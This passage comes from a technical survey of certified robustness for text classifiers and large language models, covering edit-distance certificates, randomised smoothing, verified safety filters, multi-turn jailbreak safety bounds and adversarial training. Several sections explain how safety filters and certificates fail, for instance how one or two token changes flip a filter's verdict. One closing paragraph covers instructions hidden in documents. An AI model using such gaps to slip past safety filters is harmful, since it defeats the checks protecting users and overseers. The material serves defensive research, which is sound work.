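That result is less encouraging than it sounds, because the search ends early mainly when the network is easy to fool. For a sentence of ten words with five alternatives each, there are 50 texts with one replacement, 1,125 with two and 15,000 with three. If no combination of replacements fools the network, the search has to go through all of the roughly 60 million texts. Sun and Ruan therefore limited sentence length and the number of synonyms. Their bounds are exact for the lists they use, but take longest to compute for robust networks, which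 are the ones one would most like to certify.

### Counting changed characters

The Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Ignoring capitalization, "Are you a robot?" and "are u a robt?" are 3 apart, because two deletions shorten "you" to "u" and one shortens "robot" to "robt". A ball of radius k in this distance contains exactly the texts within k edits, so every point in it is a text, and defining it requires no list of synonyms.

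Boxes approximate this ball poorly because they require a fixed number of positions, which an insertion or deletion changes. Even if only replacements are allowed, a single one can put any character at any position, so the smallest box around all texts with one replacement contains every text of that length.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) avoids boxes by calculating how much a single edit can change the network's output. If one edit changes the margin between the correct class and any other class by at most G, called a Lipschitz constant, then k edits change it by at most kG. The certified radius is the margin divided by G, rounded down. If the margin is 7 and G is 3, the radius is 2, because two edits leave a margin of at least 1 but a third might change the label.

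Abad Rocamora and colleagues find G for a convolutional network by multiplying the constants of its layers. Inserting or deleting a character changes the embedding by at most the length of that character's vector, and replacing a character changes it by at most the distance between the two characters' vectors. The largest of these values is the embedding's constant. In a convolutional layer that covers q neighbouring positions at a time, one changed vector affects up to q results, so the layer's constant is the sum of the norms of its q weight matrices.

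This product assumes the worst case in every layer, and without special training it is far too large. On SST-2 reviews, ordinary networks had constants between 129 and 2,850, and the method certified no sentences. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by its constant during training, which keeps G at 1 or below. For each dataset, the table shows the version of their network with the highest certified accuracy at one edit.

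| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Robust to one edit, by brute force | Certified for one edit | Certified for two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (topics of news items) | 74.80% | 62.07% | 38.80% | 13.93% |
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 69.69% | 45.22% | 18.69% | 1.83% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 74.57% | 67.43% | 31.37% | 5.90% |
| Fake-News (50 articles) | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 75.33% |

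Certifying an AG-News item took about a hundredth of a second, while brute force took 29 seconds for one edit and was not feasible for two. Outside the small Fake-News sample, however, the method fails to certify between a third and three fifths of the texts that are robust to a single edit. The networks are also weak classifiers. On SST-2, the same design reached 86 to 89% accuracy with ordinary training, and always choosing the more common label would score about 56%.

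This calculation still cannot be applied to transformers. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that the effect of one edit on a standard transformer has no fixed limit, and that the tokenizer would need its own constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (October 2026), a tutorial, still describes their work as a first step for text. Other recent certificates, including *AdaptDel* (2025) and *CluCERT* (2025), also count edits or changed tokens, but they rely on voting over altered texts, so their guarantees hold only with high probability.

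### Who vouches for the list

A proof over substitution sets assumes that every listed change preserves the correct label. The verifier does not check this assumption, and software usually generates the lists.

Jia and colleagues allowed each word up to eight replacements, which were its nearest neighbours within a fixed distance in an embedding that other researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart. The method therefore still uses distance in a vector space, but to choose which words go on the list. This is an improvement because people can read a list and remove words from it, which they cannot do with the points of a ball. In the earlier study from which Jia and colleagues adapted their lists, people also judged altered texts and generally found the labels unchanged.

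Words linked by a chain of similar words are not necessarily similar themselves. When Jia and colleagues linked each word to its neighbours, the neighbours to their own neighbours and so on, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary ended up in one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A network whose output never changed under any listed replacement in any text would have to treat all these words alike. A certificate for one review avoids this problem because it covers only replacements with direct neighbours of the original words. Another 24,389 words, almost half the vocabulary, had no neighbours, so the certificate covers no replacements for them.

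Whether two words are interchangeable also depends on the sentence. In one review, the attack turned "The creature looked very cheesy" into "The creature seemed supremely dorky". "Dorky" can replace "cheesy" in a description of a monster, but not of a pizza. Jia and colleagues used a language model to discard replacements that made the text much less probable. Huang and colleagues took synonyms from a database of paraphrases and required the same part of speech, which allowed "fails aloud in execution" as a variant of "fails loudly in execution". The variant is acceptable despite its poor English because the specification only requires the review to remain plainly negative.

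Bouri and colleagues point out that many certified defences assume the defender knows the attacker's synonyms, which is often unrealistic. The three attacks they ran draw replacements from three different sources, and a certificate for one source covers a word from another only if that word falls inside the box.

Even a careful list of substitutions needs checking again for each new task, because a replacement that is safe in one task can change the correct answer in another. Replacing "good" with "best" rarely turns a positive review into a negative one. But "she cooked a good meal" does not imply "she cooked the best meal", so in an inference task the same replacement can change the correct answer from "follows" to "does not follow". Casadio and colleagues note that only some work on verifying text classifiers tries to deal with such changes.

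Edit distance has no substitution list to check, but it has the same weakness. "The film is now good" and "the film is not good" are one edit apart, so a certificate of radius 1 around the first sentence would guarantee the wrong label for the second. Restricting the kinds of edit allowed, as *AdaptDel* does, can exclude some of these cases. If only deletions are allowed, "now" cannot become "not", but "not good" can still become "good".

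### Paraphrases beyond the list

The edit distance and rules such as ARC's both allow the length of a text to change, a problem Jia and colleagues had left open. Neither includes a thorough rewording such as "an enjoyable thriller" unless someone has written that phrase into a rule.

A larger edit-distance radius would not help. "Are you a robot?" has 16 characters and "Am I talking to a real person or just a chatbot?" has 48, so they are at least 32 edits apart. But "Are you a doctor?", which needs the opposite label, is only four edits from the first question. Even with a perfect verifier, a correct classifier can therefore have a certified radius of at most three edits around "Are you a robot?"

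## What can be certified about large language models

The certificates for word substitutions and edits apply to small networks that choose among a few labels. Three separate obstacles keep them from covering a large language model:

- Size: the best deterministic bounds on attention have reached transformers with about six layers, and Llama 3.1 8B has 32 much wider ones.
- Input region: people can reword a prompt in countless ways, and neither a small ball of vectors nor a list of edits contains most of them.
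- Output condition: a language model writes text, so somebody has to define "the same answer" before a verifier can prove anything about it.

A faster verifier would still need an input region that contains other prompts and a condition for the output to meet.

### When two outputs count as the same

The strictest condition for counting two outputs as the same is identical text, so answers that differ by a comma count as different. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* that every possible output is then its own class. With Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, outputs of ten tokens give about 10⁵¹ classes.

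If a certificate requires only that the next token stay the same, the model can be treated as an ordinary classifier with one class per vocabulary entry. This works well when the first token is the whole answer, such as "yes" or "no". *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), a study of tampered training data, explains why this requirement is inadequate for longer outputs. It is too weak because a different token anywhere in the output affects all the tokens after it, and too strict because it treats every other token as an error, even one that would have started an equally good sentence. The paper therefore also certifies that an attacker cannot cause a particular harmful output, which allows harmless variation.

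A third option is to compare only the answers that a program extracts from the text, such as the final number in a solution to a maths problem. The model can then word its reasoning differently each time, but the method works only for tasks with short answers that a program can find.

For open-ended text, Seferis and colleagues use a second language model as a judge. The judge can label each output harmful or harmless, match it to one of a robot's possible actions, or check whether it means the same as an earlier output. When checking for the same meaning, the program compares each new answer with the stored ones and either adds a vote to the matching class or stores the answer as a new class. However, two answers that match a third do not always match each other. A judge might match "about 5 kilos" with both "5 kilos" and "5 or 6 kilos" but not match those two with each other, so the classes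 can depend on which answer came first.

Judges also make mistakes. Suppose there are two classes, the true share of harmless outputs is p, and the judge mislabels each kind of output at the same rate e. The share that the judge labels harmless is

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

so p = (q − e)/(1 − 2e). With q = 0.9 and e = 0.05, the true share is about 0.94. Equal error rates pull any majority towards one half, so the true majority is larger than the measured one. Seferis and colleagues conclude that one can ignore the judge's errors as long as their rate is below 50%.

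That conclusion depends on the judge making errors equally often in both directions. If a judge labels 10% of harmful outputs as harmless and never mislabels a harmless one, a true harmless share of 0.45 would be measured as 0.505. The certificate would then show a harmless majority when most outputs are harmful.

### Randomised smoothing with hidden words

Randomised smoothing can be applied to large models because it needs only their outputs. It runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the most common answer. For text, a simple alteration is to hide most of the words.

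Take a text of 20 words, of which each vote keeps 4 at random. There are 4,845 ways to choose the 4 words. If an attacker changes one word, 3,876 of these choices leave that word out, and for those the model receives exactly the same input as before. Only the other 969 votes, a share of 0.20, can change. In general, with n words, s of them kept and d changed, the largest possible shift is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

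where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words out of n. Suppose the winning class has at least 0.9 of the votes and there is one rival.

| Changed words | Choices that avoid them | Largest shift | Votes the winner must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,876 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 3,060 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 2,380 | 0.51 | 0.39 |

The winner needs more than half of the votes, so the method certifies the result against two changed words but not three. There may be no three-word change that alters the result, but the proof cannot rule one out.

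Keeping fewer words per vote makes each changed word less influential. With 2 words per vote and the same vote share of 0.9, the certificate would cover four changed words. With 10 words per vote it would cover none, since a single change could affect half of the votes. But few models can classify a review correctly 90% of the time from two of its words, so the number of words kept has to balance robustness against accuracy.

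The calculation requires the true vote share, but longer texts have too many possible choices of kept words to run them all. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to keep 20 words out of 100. The method therefore runs a sample of these choices and computes a lower limit for the true share, usually with the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. To establish a share of at least 0.9 with 95% confidence, the winner needs about 916 of 1,000 votes.

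The remaining 5% is the risk that an unlucky sample made the share look too high, not the success rate of an attack. If the true share is at least 0.9, no change of two words can alter the winner, however the attacker chooses them. The risk applies to each text separately, so up to about 100 of 2,000 certificates at this level could be wrong.

The certificate applies only to the voting system. The model on its own, reading all 20 words at once, might change its answer after a single substitution, and the certificate would still be correct. A company gets the protection only if it runs the vote for every user, which can take a thousand model calls for one answer.

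Every point in the certified region is a text, so there is no embedding gap. But the region allows any word to replace any other, including "terrible" for "good", so it has the same weakness as a ball in edit distance.

### CluCERT

*CluCERT*, published in December 2025, applies this idea to ChatGPT-3.5 without access to the model's weights. It works in four steps:

1. A language model ranks the words of the input by importance, and the program keeps a fixed number of the most important ones.
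2. The program hides some of these words at random and fills the gaps with synonyms, mostly from the dictionary WordNet.
3. It embeds the altered copies, groups similar ones together and discards all but the largest group.
4. ChatGPT-3.5 answers each remaining copy, and the vote share determines how many changed words the certificate covers.

The experiments used 2,000 examples from each of three datasets, with 1,000 altered copies per example and a confidence level of 95%. The average certified radius was 1.58 words for film reviews, 3.51 for news items and 1.16 for GSM8K, a set of maths word problems where the final number has to stay the same. Hiding words without filling the gaps gave averages of 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80. The radii varied a lot between texts, and for the reviews their standard deviation was as large as the average. Generating the copies was about 6.8 times as fast as with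 an earlier method that uses a language model to fill the gaps.

*CluCERT*'s radii are safer to treat as estimates than as guarantees. The proof assumes that hiding a word the attacker changed gives the model the same input as before the change. This holds if the hidden word is left blank, but *CluCERT* replaces it with a synonym, so an attacker who changes the word can also change the synonym. The radius also counts word changes in the shortened text, but changing one word of the original could alter the importance ranking and bring several different words into the shortened version.

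In its formula for the shift, *CluCERT* multiplies Δ by a factor between 0 and 1 that describes how often a changed word affects the vote, and sets this factor to roughly the winner's vote share. This approximation assumes that votes containing the changed words resemble the other votes, but an attacker would pick the words that matter most. In the 20-word example with a vote share of 0.8, the worst-case rule leaves the winner with 0.8 − 0.37 = 0.43 after two changes, which is below the required 0.5. The approximation leaves 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.37 = 0.504, which is just above it.

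For maths problems, even a sound certificate with a radius of one word would be undesirable, because it would mean the model gives the same answer when "three apples" changes to "four apples".

### Certificates for random changes

In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) studied random changes to the input, such as a different prompt layout or accidental typing errors, instead of the worst case. They found that these changes often shift a model's scores in a consistent direction. If typing errors lower the score for "yes" by 0.5 on average, one can add 0.5 back. Their debiasing method fits a linear function that predicts the shift from the model's internal values, then subtracts the predicted shift from the scores.

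The certificate uses Chebyshev's inequality, by which a random quantity lies k or more standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 1/k². For a failure rate of at most 10%, k is √10, or about 3.2. A prompt therefore passes if the correct answer's margin is at least the average shift plus about 3.2 standard deviations.

The table gives the average share of prompts that passed on tasks where the first token decides the answer. The last column is the relative change in accuracy on unaltered prompts.

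| Model | Random changes | Certified before debiasing | Certified after | Effect on ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | layout | 7.9% | 17.4% | −4.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B | layout | 8.9% | 36.4% | −3.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B | layout | 9.4% | 55.7% | −2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | typing errors and similar | 20.7% | 29.5% | −16.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | typing errors and similar | 8.8% | 13.5% | −12.8% |
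| Qwen-3-8B | typing errors and similar | 32.4% | 63.8% | −1.1% |

Debiasing needs access to the model's weights, but the debiased model answers in a single pass, without voting. When Zhou and colleagues tested altered versions of the certified prompts, accuracy was close to 100%, above the guaranteed 90%. They selected tasks on which the models did reasonably well and random changes lowered accuracy somewhat, so the percentages do not apply to tasks in general.

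This certificate covers at least 90% of the random variants of a prompt, rather than every text within a set number of word changes. If the model fails on 10% of the variants, someone who tries twenty at random has an 88% chance of finding a failure. The certificate is therefore much better suited to a form that customers fill in carelessly than to a filter that people are trying to defeat.

### Voting with text and images

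Safety filters do face attackers. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) certified the robustness of LLaVA-Guard, a filter that reads text and images together, on cases where the text and image each look harmless but are unsafe together. Their method takes a vote over the filter's outputs on randomly altered copies of the input, replacing random tokens in the text and adding random noise to the image. Certifying the text and image separately would not be enough, because an attacker can change both at once.

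When the attacker could replace any tokens, the average certificate covered 1.02 changed tokens with text smoothing alone and 0.33 with joint smoothing. Delattre and colleagues say these figures are low because one or two tokens are often enough to turn an unsafe prompt into a safe one. When the attacker could only add tokens at the end, the averages were 3.26 and 3.07. These averages come from 100 examples that at least one of the methods could certify. The joint certificate used 10,000 votes per input and took about 500 seconds on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. A faster version took 44 seconds but gave smaller radii.

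The system also reports "unsafe" whenever the share of unsafe votes is above 0.0046%, which is far below a majority. At the confidence level Delattre and colleagues use, four unsafe votes out of 10,000 are enough to establish that the share for an unaltered input exceeds this threshold. A threshold this low makes it hard for an attacker to stop the filter from reporting "unsafe", but it makes false alarms more likely.

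### Certificates about how often a model does harm

Other methods bound a probability instead of certifying every input in a region. *Lumos* (2025) draws prompts at random from a specified distribution and checks the responses. If 299 random prompts all get safe responses, one can conclude with 95% confidence that the model responds safely to at least 99% of prompts from that distribution. This result gives little assurance about a prompt that an attacker chooses, which may be among the remaining 1% or outside the distribution.

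One can also fix the prompt and bound the probability that the model's random choices lead to a harmful output. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ordinary sampling usually gives a lower bound of zero, because well-trained models produce harmful outputs so rarely that none appears in the sample. Its method therefore steers generation towards harmful outputs and accounts for the steering when computing the bound. A positive lower bound proves that the model has at least that probability of producing a harmful output on that prompt.

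*C-SafeGen* (2026) applies risk limits during generation. A guardrail model checks the text as it appears, and the program adjusts which tokens the language model may produce. The guarantee depends on what the guardrail model classifies as unsafe.

Conversations are harder to certify because an attacker can adapt to each reply. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) computed lower limits on how often six models stay safe. Over five turns, the limit was 0.55 for GPT-4o, 0.51 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.28 for Vicuna, all of which were old models by then. Under the strongest attack tested, the models' safety rates exceeded the limits by 0.19 to 0.30. This is consistent with the limits being correct but cannot prove it, because a stronger attack might succeed more often. Even if it is correct, a guaranteed safety rate of 0.55 is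 far too low to rely on.

### A verified filter in front of the model

Instead of certifying a large model, one can verify a small classifier that decides which messages reach it. The robot-question classifier of Casadio and colleagues could be part of a system that works like this:

1. An embedding model turns the user's message into a vector.
2. A small verified classifier labels the vector "asking" or "not asking".
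3. If the label is "asking", ordinary software sends a fixed reply, such as "I am an automated assistant", and the language model never sees the message.

This design removes two of the obstacles, because the classifier is small enough for a complete verifier and its output is a label. The remaining obstacle is the input region. Every message whose vector lies in a verified region is guaranteed to get the fixed reply, but nobody has proved that the embedding model maps every robot question into such a region. In the experiments, the verified regions were boxes, and most of the reworded robot questions fell outside them.

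The proof is useful before deployment, when nobody knows which messages will arrive. After deployment, the software could check whether each new message lies in a verified region, but once it has computed the message's vector, running the classifier takes a fraction of a second and gives the label directly.

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to toxic-prompt filters built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They verified only the last step of each filter, which computes one weighted sum of the final internal vector's entries and turns it into a score between 0 and 1. Interval bounds therefore give the exact lowest score on a box. They drew boxes around the vectors of 10,000 toxic prompts and checked whether every vector in a box scores above the filter's threshold.

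None of the filters passed, whether tested with one large box or several smaller ones. Kezins and colleagues describe this as proof of "safety holes", but some of the prompts used to draw the boxes scored as low as 0.002 to 0.070, far below every threshold. A box that contains a misclassified prompt is bound to fail, so ordinary testing had already shown that the filters were imperfect. The experiment does not answer the more interesting question of whether boxes around correctly classified prompts would pass.

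The boxes also missed many toxic prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, a single box contained only 23% of new toxic prompts. Yet this filter was the most accurate of the three in ordinary tests, classifying 98.5% of test prompts correctly. Its vectors for toxic prompts are apparently too scattered for a box to fit them well.

Kezins and colleagues then replaced the boxes with bell-shaped probability distributions fitted to the same vectors, and calculated the share of each distribution that lies above the threshold. This share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for BERT. These figures describe the fitted distributions, which may differ from the real distribution of toxic prompts. Lowering the threshold raised BERT's share to 100%, but the filter then also flagged 59 of 100 harmless test prompts.

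Filters on a model's output also face a theoretical limit. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers policies that no algorithm can check in every case, such as a rule that programs written by the model must never perform a forbidden action. A filter can stop every violation of such a policy, for instance by blocking all outputs, but any filter that does so must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. The result does not rule out useful filters. It also does not apply in the same way when outputs have a maximum length, because an exact filter then exists in principle, even if no general method can construct it.

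### Image and audio inputs

Many language models now accept images, and an epsilon-ball around an image is as meaningful for them as for an ordinary image classifier. The same is true of sound recordings, and Casadio and colleagues note that one can treat raw audio as continuous.

Seferis and colleagues certified LLaVA 1.6, an open model that answers questions about pictures. They kept a harmful request fixed, added random noise to the accompanying image and had the language model Gemma 2 judge whether each response was harmful. If the share of harmless responses is p and the noise has standard deviation σ, the harmless majority survives every change to the image within a Euclidean radius of

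r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the value they used, the radius is about 0.64.

For an image with 150,528 pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, this allows about 26,600 of the values to move by one grey level. Unlike the certified balls around tokens, the ball therefore contains an enormous number of other storable images. It is still small, because if all the values changed equally, each could move by less than half a grey level.

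Using 100 noisy images instead of 10,000 roughly halved the certified radius. On four A100 graphics processors, 100 images took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds. For one of the requests shown in detail, the method could not certify anything because LLaVA gave mostly harmful responses to the noisy images.

Delattre and colleagues report much larger image radii, averaging 3.76 when the attacker may also add one token. Most of the difference comes from the voting threshold. If the attacker changes only the image, the radius for a threshold τ is σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). When half of the votes for an image are "unsafe", its radius is 0 under majority voting but 3.9σ when τ is 0.0046%.

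Neither certificate covers changes such as a different size or drawing style. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* uses text prompts to find a direction in the model's internal space that represents such a change, and certifies how far one can move in that direction without changing the predicted class. This brings back a version of the embedding gap, because someone has to check that the direction corresponds to the change in the picture.

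### Numerical error

Regions of vectors are also meaningful for rounding errors, which can produce vectors that come from no text. In the standard model of computer arithmetic, which *TAO* (2025) uses for Qwen3-8B and BERT-large, each operation returns the exact result multiplied by 1 + δ, where δ is at most a small number u in either direction. If a program rounds a number twice in this way, the relative error is at most

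(1 + u)² − 1 = 2u + u²

For the 16-bit format bfloat16, u is 1/256, so the limit is about 0.8%.

Such limits help customers check whether a provider ran the model it promised. Customers cannot demand identical numbers because different processors round differently, but results from the promised model must fall within the calculated error limits. According to *TAO*, results from a different model or from undeclared compression typically fall far outside them.

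A ball is often the wrong shape for this purpose. If a program subtracts 999 from 1,000 and each number has a relative error of up to 1/256, the result could be off by almost 8, although the correct answer is 1. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) shows that a tolerance proportional to the result fails in such cases, and calculates a separate error limit for each coordinate. These limits form a box that is wide in the coordinates where large numbers nearly cancel and narrow in the others.

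Error limits for single steps do not automatically give a useful limit for a whole answer. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) derives an error limit for an entire transformer by combining the errors of its parts. *Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* (2026) certifies each step of a compressed attention calculation while the model is running. The error stayed near the permitted level at each step but accumulated over 32 layers and many generated tokens. At a context length of about 8,000 tokens, the compressed model scored 6.9 percentage points lower than the original, mainly because of mistakes on tasks that require exact copying.

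### Training against changed embeddings

Balls around token vectors can also be useful in training, even if they contain no other text. Continuous adversarial training extends the robust training of classifiers to language models. It shifts each token vector in a harmful request by up to ε to make a harmful response more likely, then trains the model to respond safely to the shifted request. It also trains on ordinary requests so that the model stays useful. Finding these shifts is much faster than finding actual texts that cause a harmful response, because the search can follow the gradient.

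This training proves nothing about any region, but there is fairly good evidence that it helps against real text attacks meant to bypass a model's safety training. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) reports that 2024 work by Xhonneux and colleagues considerably improved robustness to text attacks, with orders of magnitude less computation than training on such attacks. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) tested a variant on six language models against six kinds of text attack and found that it balanced safety and usefulness better than the original method.

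Fu and Wang also offer a theory of why the training works. For a simplified transformer that learns linear relationships from examples, they prove an upper limit on the error under attack, and this limit falls as the training radius grows. The theorem explains how protection can carry over from the embeddings to the inputs that produce them, but it assumes those inputs are continuous vectors drawn from a normal distribution, whereas real inputs are discrete tokens.

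Several researchers have added text attacks back into training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such method, MixAT, which trains on both perturbed embeddings and some text attacks, and takes about as long as training on perturbed embeddings alone.

*SecPO* (2026) found no benefit from embedding training for a related problem, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads. Across six versions of embedding training on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attacks succeeded in 2.2 to 7.0% of cases, compared with 1.8% after training on a fixed set of texts. The comparison covers one model and one training method, and 1.8% left little room for improvement. For the remaining experiments, the researchers trained on text attacks, partly because the attackers they had in mind can only supply text.
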